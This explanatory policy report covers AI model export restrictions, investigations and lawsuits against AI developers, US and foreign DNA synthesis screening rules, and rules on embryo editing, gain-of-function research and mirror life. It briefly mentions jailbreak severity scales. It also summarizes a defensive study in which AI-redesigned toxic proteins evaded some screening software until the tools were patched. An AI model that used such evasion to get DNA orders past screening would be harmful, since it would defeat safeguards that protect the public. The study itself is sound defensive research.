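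Another weakness is that nobody outside the government knew what standard Anthropic had failed to meet. Lutnick didn't publish the order or his reasons, and the letter became public only when Bloomberg obtained it four days later. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow ones would stop nearly all new releases if the policy applied to every company. It has since begun drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Jailbreaks would be rated by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. A government could use a scale like this to decide when to intervene, but it would need to check the companies' scores because companies have an interest in low ones.

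The secrecy was especially harmful because Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the administration. On February 27 and March 3, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record justifying these measures "slim". But Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals court panel found the Pentagon justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models.

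Hegseth celebrated the export order in June, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that some people suspected the administration of targeting Anthropic. The limits on GPT-5.6 make targeting less likely but don't rule it out, since OpenAI never had to withdraw a product that customers were already using.

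Private negotiation ended the restrictions, so the next company has no rule to follow. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needs its own AI. The Commerce Department published a major export rule in November, but it covers advanced chips and remote access to computing power, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also formally removed an unenforced control on the weights of advanced models. That control would have been a more natural basis for restricting Fable 5.

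Existing powers also depend on officials wanting to use them. As of July, Kessler's bureau hadn't added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025. That was the longest gap since 2008, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank cited by S&P Global.

### Investigations and lawsuits

Consumer protection law is slower, but it gives companies a better chance to defend themselves. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards, among other things. The FTC can demand documents and testimony right away, but to make a company change its behaviour, it has to negotiate a settlement, win a case before its own administrative judge or persuade a federal court to issue an injunction.

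FTC orders can be severe but slow. In December 2023 the agency banned Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had used the system from 2012 to 2020, so the ban came about three years after it stopped. The FTC's investigation of Facebook's privacy practices was faster, but it still took 16 months, from March 2018 to July 2019, to produce a settlement.

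California's attorney general has sued OpenAI. Under the state's unfair competition law, the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction and for penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which can result in a large total for a product with millions of users. An earlier case under that law, against Johnson & Johnson over its pelvic mesh implants, began in May 2016 and did not reach a judgment until January 2020. The company then appealed.

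In the most ambitious suit, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court on November 12, 2026, to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal. They also rely on California's laws against unfair business practices. Under the unfair competition law, private plaintiffs can win an injunction but no penalties, and they have to show that they lost money or property because of the conduct. That is hard to show when the main harm is a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The companies can also point out that California's legislature considered the risks of frontier models when it passed SB 53 and chose to regulate their development rather than ban it.

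A judge could issue a preliminary injunction within months if the nonprofits seemed likely to win. An injunction looks improbable, because the judge would have to stop much of an industry based on a disputed forecast. Even without an injunction, the nonprofits could demand internal safety records that the public has never seen if the court rejects the companies' first attempts to have the suit dismissed.

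## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Synthesis screening applies when somebody tries to turn a design into physical DNA, a later stage than government orders and lawsuits, which can keep a dangerous AI model away from its users. A laboratory that needs a gene usually buys it. A researcher sends the sequence to a supplier as text, and the supplier makes the molecule and ships it. Screening happens after the supplier receives the order and before it ships the DNA. Many American suppliers have screened voluntarily for well over a decade. On November 5, 2026, the US government issued its first screening policy with independent testing and real penalties, but it applies only to people and institutions that receive federal research money.

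### From the order to the parcel

The supplier's software first compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It checks both the DNA and the proteins that the DNA would produce. Under the US guidance of 2010, an order needed a closer look if its best match in a public database was a regulated pathogen or toxin. Many of these matches are false alarms, so a person with biological training has to review them.

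Vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses, so the supplier checks the customer's name, institution and address as well as the sequence. If the sequence is worrying, the supplier also asks what the customer wants it for and whether that fits the customer's work. It then accepts the order, refuses it or asks for more evidence. If doubts remain, US guidance advises the supplier to contact a specialist at the nearest FBI office (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

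Suppliers are a useful control point because a digital design can't infect anyone until someone makes it, and ordering the DNA is one of the easiest ways to do that. But a customer whom one supplier refuses can try another. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that firms with about 80% of the world's production capacity screen voluntarily.

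Both figures can be right, because the biggest companies tend to screen and some small ones may do so without publishing anything. Coverage of 80% would protect less here than under many other safety rules, because a malicious customer would look for a supplier among the other 20%.

### Twenty years of voluntary rules

The first serious warning came in 2002, when scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook built a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Two years later George Church, a Harvard biologist, proposed that suppliers check every order and that a clearing house look for related orders at other companies. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA, chosen to be as harmless as possible, under an invented company name and had it sent to a house in London. That December a federal advisory board recommended mandatory common standards.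 It also wanted federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that met them.

A government working group preferred voluntary guidance, which needed no regulator and was easier to revise than a statute. Meanwhile, the industry disagreed about how carefully to screen orders. In 2009 two of the largest suppliers proposed a fast, cheap check with no human review, but they withdrew it after critics pointed out that many firms already did better. The two then founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) with three other companies. Its members agreed to have experts review any order that might involve a pathogen or toxin. The Department of Health and Human Services published its guidance in October 2010.

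Most suppliers were following the guidance by 2015, according to a report that Epstein and colleagues cite. Updating it proved harder. In 2018 Canadian researchers published a method for building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, and the White House began a review that soon lapsed. The department started again in 2020 and finished the update in October 2023, thirteen years after the first version.

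President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed that same month, called for the funding rule that the advisory board had recommended in 2006. The White House published the resulting framework on April 29, 2024. From April 26, 2025, researchers with federal grants were supposed to buy only from suppliers that declared they followed it. But President Trump had revoked Biden's order in January. On May 5, he signed Executive Order 14292, which dealt mainly with dangerous research but also gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

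The replacement took 18 months, and in the meantime it was unclear which rules applied. Epstein and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that Trump's order had rescinded the framework and that researchers disagreed about whether the 2023 guidance was still in effect. But Ram (2026) wrote in Law360 on October 2 that the framework's stricter second stage would begin on October 13 and that the guidance promised for it had not appeared. The new policy came out about three weeks after October 13.

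| | 2010 guidance | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Condition of federal research funding | Condition of federal research funding |
| What suppliers check | Double-stranded DNA, for dangerous stretches of at least 200 units | DNA and RNA, for stretches of 200 units, then 50 from October 2026 | Every DNA or RNA order of 50 units or more |
| Who checks the supplier | Nobody | The supplier itself | A federal agency |
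| Benchtop synthesizers | Not covered | Sellers check the buyer | The machine must also refuse unauthorized jobs |
| Records | 8 years | At least 3 years | At least 8 years |

The new policy will be fully in force in October 2027, 25 years after the poliovirus experiment. The enactment delay, counted from the advisory board's recommendation in 2006, was almost 20 years, nearly three times the average for a US workplace safety standard. The implementation delay is only 11 months. Voluntary screening covered much of the market in the meantime, which made the long wait less dangerous.

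### What the 2026 policy requires

The policy, formally the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), requires anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another grantee, to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains how suppliers qualify. They must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.

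The biggest change is that suppliers no longer assess their own screening. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences and stage mock attacks on both the screening systems and the suppliers. The screening systems will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. That could help investigators notice a customer who tries several suppliers, a pattern no single supplier can see.

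A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and for up to five years. The violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to supervise purchases themselves. The policy ties compliance to the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government.

New benchtop synthesizers must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, worries about the many older machines already in laboratories, which the rule doesn't cover. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange them but doesn't require it. Her comments to *Science* appear in a Chinese summary by 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. She also points out that people can alter DNA in many ways without ordering any.

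In the same summary, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) welcomes the policy but criticizes the 50-nucleotide minimum, because a terrorist could use shorter pieces. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work, share some of this concern. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, they write that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough because of recent laboratory advances. They are funding methods that can check shorter pieces, but concede that screening may one day protect less well than they had hoped.

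The schedule depends heavily on NIST, whose duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but notes that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. If NIST is late, suppliers won't have a verified system to use, and researchers won't have certified suppliers to buy from. The government would then have to postpone the rule or delay ordinary research. The EU faced the same problem with its AI Act and chose to postpone.

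Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier, whether or not it screens orders. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Under the policy, agencies should implement the rules in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but there is no means of enforcing this. Executive Order 14292 also set a deadline of November 2025 for a strategy to cover privately funded research, but according to Epstein and colleagues none had appeared by June 2026. Many suppliers will probably screen all their customers anyway, because running separate systems for federally funded and private buyers is a nuisance, but a supplier that sells only to private buyers has little reason to start screening.

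### How well screening works

In a 2024 test, Esvelt and two colleagues placed disguised orders with 38 suppliers for DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. Thirty-six suppliers shipped the material, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members tested. Current procedures should have caught the orders if they had been undisguised, because the virus is on the US list of regulated pathogens.

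The IGSC called the study misleading, saying that the suppliers knew the orders were connected to prominent MIT laboratories and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. But Zakaria and colleagues describe the buyer as a fictitious organization with no laboratory. If suppliers relied on the link to MIT, the results don't show how they would check an unknown customer, though they suggest that a respected name can make a supplier less careful. In either case, the sequence checks didn't stop the orders, and a supplier that sees nothing wrong with a sequence has less reason to question the customer.

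Kane and Parker interviewed 18 companies at about the same time, in a survey that Epstein and colleagues summarize. The suppliers said they treated every order as suspect until they had checked it, but their methods and the sensitivity of their software differed. Kane and Parker blamed these differences on the lack of standardized oversight.

In October 2025, *Science* published a study of whether AI could defeat screening software. The team included people from Microsoft, two large DNA suppliers and several developers of screening tools. They used AI to redesign harmful proteins and ran the designs through the software, without making any of the proteins. Some of the redesigned sequences got past some of the tools. The researchers didn't test whether the altered proteins were still harmful, so the study doesn't show that the designs would have worked as weapons.

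The developers then wrote a software patch, and on a second attempt the tools flagged all but 3% of the malicious sequences. Companies had installed the fixes before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. This was very fast by the standards of safety regulation, and it worked without government involvement because the people who could fix the flaw had helped find it.

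A 3% miss rate would be excellent for catching careless customers but is less reassuring against someone who can keep trying new designs. A later test of the updated tools found that they varied in how well they performed when sequences came in short pieces. AI-designed viral genomes may be even harder to catch. NIST has been developing benchmarks that measure what a tool can detect, so that a supplier wouldn't pass just by checking orders against a fixed list.

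Sentinel Bio wants 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests by 2030, and more than 80% to screen both orders and customers. The first target will be hard to meet if the 2024 test is representative. NIST's mock attacks should show how much the suppliers that seek certification still need to improve.

### Why suppliers want a law and don't have one

Large DNA suppliers are asking for more regulation, which companies rarely do. In Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an executive whose company sells synthetic DNA explains that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. A competitor that skips it may win the order. Screening also makes up a larger share of the cost of an order as DNA gets cheaper, because the price of an expert's time hasn't fallen with it. A legal duty to screen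 would put the same burden on every supplier.

Suppliers also want to help write the rules before there is an attack with mail-order DNA, which would probably lead to much harsher rules and could ruin the whole industry's reputation. A 2004 law made it a serious crime to synthesize the smallpox virus without permission, but defined the virus so broadly that the ban arguably covered the smallpox vaccine. Suppliers feared that they could commit a felony by filling an ordinary order.

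Large companies may have a less admirable motive, because compliance is easier for them than for small rivals. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that a badly designed rule could entrench the large companies. SecureDNA and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) give away screening software, which helps, but a supplier still has to connect it to its ordering system and pay somebody to review what it flags.

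Outside support is unusually broad. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reported that researchers, security experts and former White House officials published an open letter on June 3, 2026, asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, along with the Nobel laureate David Baker. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, the signatories want the same rules for every manufacturer, records that investigators can trace, and action in the current session of Congress. Compulsory screening would cost the AI companies little, since DNA suppliers would bear most of the cost, but the suppliers are asking for it too.

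Congress has two main bills to choose from. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on January 29, 2026. It would make every supplier with American customers screen orders and buyers, and audits and mock attacks would check the results, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Beyond DNA orders, the bill provides for a review of the government's existing biosecurity powers, which the executive branch would have to start acting on, and a programme at NIST to test new safeguards, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

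The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Its stated purpose is only to improve the security of DNA and RNA synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce. ChinaTalk describes a House bill by Representatives Pfluger and Houlahan, apparently this one, as narrower than the Senate's. A narrow bill does less about other biological risks but may be easier to pass, because fewer committees can claim jurisdiction over it. Claims by multiple committees slowed the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

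The main obstacle seems to be Congress. Mehta and Hopkins blame partisan conflict and disputes over jurisdiction, which can sink even bills that both parties like. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which would have made screening mandatory, was introduced in July 2023 and failed. Experts also disagree about how urgent the matter is. Some think that universities' existing oversight is enough and that compulsory screening would be mostly for show, while others think AI could let many more people engineer a pandemic. Legislators who hear both views and see that the large suppliers already screen orders can easily delay acting.

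State legislatures haven't filled the gap. A Maryland bill to certify suppliers failed in 2021 after a technology trade group argued that the federal government should do this instead. Since 2022, California has told its state universities to buy from suppliers with safeguards, and a bill introduced there in February 2026 would regulate suppliers and equipment makers directly. Gammack supports the California bill but thinks buyers could easily get around rules that vary from state to state.

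Like the federal AI bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 will lapse in January unless they pass. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and pass the result early in the new Congress, and the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year. On that schedule, a screening requirement covering private buyers could be in place by about the first half of 2028, though suppliers would then need some time to comply. A statute would also be harder to undo than NSTM-6, which a future president can rewrite as easily as Trump replaced Biden's framework.

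### Rules abroad and the pull of the American market

The United Kingdom published guidance on October 8, 2024, that covers suppliers, buyers and makers of benchtop machines. It resembles the 2023 American guidance. It is voluntary, so a British supplier that ignores it faces no penalty.

The European Union has proposed going further. The European Commission's Biotech Act, proposed on December 16, 2025, would require every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU to screen its orders, whoever pays for them. Benchtop machines would need built-in screening, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the Act to be adopted in 2027, after an enactment delay of one to two years. That would be much quicker than the EU's AI Act, but enforcement would again depend on national authorities.

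New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would also make screening compulsory. It has stalled because the same bill would change the rules on genetically modified organisms, which are far more controversial. A separate screening bill might have passed by now.

China has about 34% of the world's suppliers but no national requirement that they screen orders. But at least two of its largest companies have joined the IGSC, GenScript as a founding member and BGI in 2017. ChinaTalk argues that China has its own reasons to act, since its leaders don't want to be blamed for another pandemic, and calls for adding screening to the agenda of the US-China talks on AI.

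Mehta and Hopkins think that American rules could spread screening without a treaty. US customers buy roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so a foreign supplier that wants their business would have to screen. Once it had a system, it would probably use it for other customers too. They therefore estimate that US regulation could reduce the risk from about half of global orders. BGI and GenScript both adopted screening when no Chinese law required it, which supports the argument.

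The estimate assumes a law that covers the whole US market, but NSTM-6 covers only buyers with federal money. Mehta and Hopkins cite a figure that 75% of US life-science research is federally funded. If federally funded researchers also bought 75% of the synthetic DNA sold in the US, the policy would reach about 23% to 30% of world purchases. The real share is probably lower, because pharmaceutical companies are among the largest buyers.

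Screening half of all orders would remove less than half of the danger, because nearly all orders are harmless and the rare malicious buyer would avoid the suppliers that screen. American buying power has the most influence over large exporters, which are the most likely to screen already, and little over small firms that sell only to nearby laboratories. In IBBIS interviews across 15 African countries, researchers said that their suppliers did little or no screening, largely because few governments there had clear rules.

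Market pressure still helps because it reduces the number of careless suppliers, and a buyer who has to search for one is more likely to attract attention. The EU's law would add a second large market with similar demands, and suppliers could meet both more cheaply if regulators accepted the same certificate. That certificate could be based on the international standard for screening double-stranded DNA, which has existed since 2024. For firms outside both markets, Zakaria and colleagues recommend starting with a basic sequence check and simple proof of the customer's identity. They fear that small suppliers would abandon screening if governments demanded the most advanced methods immediately.

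## Rules for gene editing and dangerous biological research

Screening controls who can buy DNA, but not what laboratories do with materials they already have. Other rules bar doctors from starting pregnancies with edited embryos or restrict gain-of-function research. A few scientists and governments have also begun to rule out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells. International rules have covered engineered crops for more than twenty years, and the European Union is loosening its own.

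| Rule | First serious warning or complaint | Concrete proposal | Adoption | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bar on trials with edited embryos | March 2015 | Mid-2015 | December 2015 | At once |
| China's criminal ban on implanting edited embryos | March 2015 | 2020 | December 2020 | March 2021 |
| US ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research | Late 2011 | May 2025 | July 2026 | Planned for November 2026 |
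| US ban on funding mirror organisms | December 2024 | December 2024 | July 2026 | Planned for November 2026 |
| Cartagena Protocol on engineered organisms | 1992 | 1995 | January 2000 | September 2003 |
| Looser EU rules for edited crops | July 2018 | July 2023 | Negotiators agreed in December 2025 | 2028 at the earliest |

### Edited embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but breaking them wasn't a crime in itself. A court in Shenzhen therefore convicted him of illegal medical practice in December 2019 and sent him to prison for three years.

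China then filled the gap with two laws. Its civil code has required research on human genes and embryos to respect health and ethics since January 2021. Since March 2021, its criminal law has made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison. The new offence took effect 28 months after the announcement, and a third edited child had been born by then.

The United States restricted heritable gene editing before anyone had created a gene-edited baby. In March 2015, two groups of scientists warned in *Nature* and *Science* that CRISPR had made such editing a practical possibility. That December, Congress added a spending condition, called a rider, to the annual budget law. The rider bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves trials of new treatments, from using its money even to acknowledge an application for a trial that involves a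 deliberately modified embryo. Such a trial is illegal without FDA approval, so the rider works as a ban.

The rider took effect nine months after the warning, which is very fast for a national rule. Congress could act that quickly because the rider is a single paragraph in a bill it had to pass anyway. But the rider lapses with each budget unless Congress renews it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out, and the full committee restored it.

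The wording has also kept the FDA from considering mitochondrial donation, which doesn't edit genes. Doctors replace a mother's faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, with a donor's. Britain legalized the technique in 2015 under a licensing system, and doctors in Newcastle reported in 2025 that eight babies had been born using it. American families with mitochondrial diseases have had no legal way to join a trial, and because the FDA can't review applications, it can't tell Congress whether the evidence has improved.

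American companies are now preparing for the rider to be lifted. Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, according to Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026). Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, later founded Origin Genomics, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*.

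By late September, Origin was testing gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos. This is legal with private money, and the government has little influence over it because Congress has refused since 1996 to fund research that destroys embryos, so there are no grants to withdraw. The rider becomes an obstacle only when a company wants to start a pregnancy. Tie told NPR in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) that she hopes to collect enough data to persuade Congress to lift the rider.

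Her case rests on families like Nicole and Asaf Ezra, who have invested in Origin and given it three embryos. Nicole has an inherited condition that leads to bowel cancer, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. Couples like them can already use IVF and implant only embryos without the mutation. The Ezras tried this several times and got one healthy embryo, but the pregnancy ended in a miscarriage. Editing would help couples who produce too few unaffected embryos. Their need is real, but there are far fewer of them than the "hundreds of millions" of people with inherited diseases whom Tie mentions, since embryo testing would work for most of those people's families.

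Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, thinks companies like Origin give people false hope and that a mistake by one of them could set the whole field back. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at the University of California, Berkeley, doesn't believe their real aim is to prevent disease and says they are in the business of "baby improvement". Tie denies any interest in enhancement. Whatever her intentions, a method that safely corrects one mutation would also be available to companies with other plans.

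Part of the biotechnology industry wants more restraint. In May 2025, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents companies, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Their members mostly edit the cells of existing patients, who don't pass the changes on. A second scandal over edited babies could easily turn the public against that work too.

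A moratorium that no government adopts wouldn't bind a company that rejects it. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries. Of these countries, 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. Many countries still lack a clear rule, and a fertility clinic could offer the procedure by operating in just one of them. R. Alta Charo, an emerita professor of law and bioethics, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism" will come next.

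### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

The American dispute over gain-of-function research began in late 2011, when word spread that two laboratories had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers halted such work for about a year, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. The government acted in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. According to HHS, the US health department, it stopped releasing money for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading through the air among mammals.

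The pause took effect at once, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, kept funding some of these experiments. Francis Collins, then the agency's director, acknowledged this, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). From then on, a panel in the health department was supposed to weigh the risks and benefits of the most dangerous proposals.

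Britschgi (2025) writes in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. The agencies that wanted to fund the research also decided which proposals the panel would see, so the low number is weak evidence that few experiments were dangerous enough to need review.

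In May 2024 the Biden administration published a stricter policy on risky pathogen studies. It required special review for more studies but was narrower than a version proposed the year before, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control, gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). Scientists who worry about losing useful virus research were also largely optimistic.

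Universities had a year to prepare for the policy. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but President Trump ordered his science office to replace it the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

#### The 2025 order and what followed

The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (Executive Order 14292, 2025) called for an end to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and for a suspension of such research in the United States until a new policy was ready. It gave the White House science office 120 days, until September 2, 2025, to write that policy. The policy is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

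Because the suspension came before the rule, delay kept people from doing work that the rule might allow, whereas delay normally leaves them free to do what a future rule will forbid. In July 2025 the NIH suspended funding for 40 projects. ASM (2025), the American Society for Microbiology, wrote on behalf of 40 organizations that the agency had halted tuberculosis experiments that scientists had done safely for more than 40 years. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a leading opponent of gain-of-function research, complained to Britschgi that the list contained almost no virus research. He accused the NIH's virology staff of not reporting the dangerous projects.

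Both complaints can be true. The order covers any change that makes an agent resistant to useful treatments, if the work could have significant consequences for society. Researchers often study resistant bacteria to learn how a drug works, so the order, read literally, may well apply to tuberculosis laboratories. It also relied on grant officers and scientists to identify their own projects, so an office could list too many projects if it was cautious or too few if it was reluctant.

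The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) restricts gain-of-function research and some research abroad. Agencies may not fund life-science work in "countries of concern", and they must assess the risks before funding worrying projects in other countries with weak oversight. The government won't fund "dangerous" gain-of-function research. This is work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or weakening a vaccine's effect, and that could seriously harm society. Agencies may fund "potential" gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of the same outcomes, only after a new federal review body confirms that it doesn't belong in the banned group.

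The policy is also meant to close the gap that Ebright described. Scientists must declare in writing whether their work falls into either group. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that work falls into neither, and a researcher who makes a false declaration can lose federal funding for up to five years. If an experiment unexpectedly turns dangerous, the researcher must stop and report it within 24 hours. But the funding agencies set up the review body, and it only makes recommendations. Creating an independent regulator would require an act of Congress.

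#### Vague scope and lost research

ASM (2026) calls the line between "dangerous" and "potential" research ambiguous, and the policy's definitions support this. A project counts as potentially dangerous if experts would expect one of the outcomes with "a non-trivial likelihood", and it moves into the banned group when there is "a substantial risk". Nobody has defined the boundary between the two. The harm to society can be a surge in hospital admissions or the loss of agricultural trade, which is a much lower threshold than a pandemic.

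Even people who wanted stricter rules share this worry. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch says the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, the Johns Hopkins biosecurity researcher who welcomed the 2024 rules, thinks the new ones are meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

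The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, sees the flexibility as a strength. He argues in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that no list can cover everything biologists may come up with, so somebody has to judge the doubtful cases one by one. He has a point, because the earlier policies relied on lists of named pathogens, and a list can't include one that nobody has made yet. But judging case by case is fair only if the judges work quickly and publish their reasons. The review body is supposed to finish within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases, but only "to the extent practicable", and it has to report publicly only once a year.

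The dispute about benefits is harder to settle. In *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026), Shahbaz Salehi, who runs infection control at a California hospital, argues that hospitals can't prevent new infections unless scientists keep studying the worst pathogens. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's director, denies that dangerous gain-of-function research protects anyone from pandemics and warns that an accidental leak could start one. He also believes such research produced the virus behind COVID-19, but this remains unproven.

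Supporters and critics of the policy are partly talking about different experiments. Most work on dangerous pathogens doesn't make them more dangerous, and the policy says it doesn't prohibit the development of essential vaccines and treatments. Their real disagreement is about a small number of experiments whose benefits are uncertain and whose worst outcome would be catastrophic. A funding ban on those experiments is easy to defend, but it is much harder to justify freezing tuberculosis research for over a year because officials haven't worked out which experiments they meant to ban.

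#### Still waiting for instructions

The policy gave the agencies until October 18 (90 days) to create the review body and until November 17 (120 days) to tell universities how to comply. Universities have until January 16, 2027, to set up their own committees. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* therefore gives mid-November as the policy's expected start.

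On November 24, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for its researchers, included no NIH guidance on the policy and advised them to keep watching for it. The agencies could say they still have time, since a different passage of the policy gives them 180 days to issue the same guidance. The NIH issued its instructions for the DNA screening policy only eight days after that policy came out.

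According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged research stays paused until the agency's requirements are ready. Scientists who dislike the policy therefore have a good reason to want it in force soon. By contrast, opponents of new rules usually benefit from delay, as did most of the companies that objected to the EU's AI rules.

Private research is the larger gap. A company or foundation that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy, and the government admits in a footnote that it needs a new statute to stop all such work. Universities that receive federal money must report privately funded projects to their main funding agency every year, so officials will learn of some of them. Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act (S. 854) would create an executive-branch board to review high-risk proposals, but it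 too deals with federal funding.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life uses one form for its proteins and the opposite one for its DNA. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of such molecules, and nobody can build one yet.

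On December 12, 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against trying to create mirror bacteria, whose key molecules would be mirror images of those found in nature. They thought such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and might have few natural enemies. They estimated that building one would take at least ten years. They asked researchers not to pursue the work and funders not to pay for it unless new evidence showed that it was safe, but they wanted research on mirror-image drugs to continue.

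The warning was persuasive partly because its signers included Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who had been working towards a mirror cell herself and gave up the project. Scientists and funders have since met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where research should stop, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but none of this is binding.

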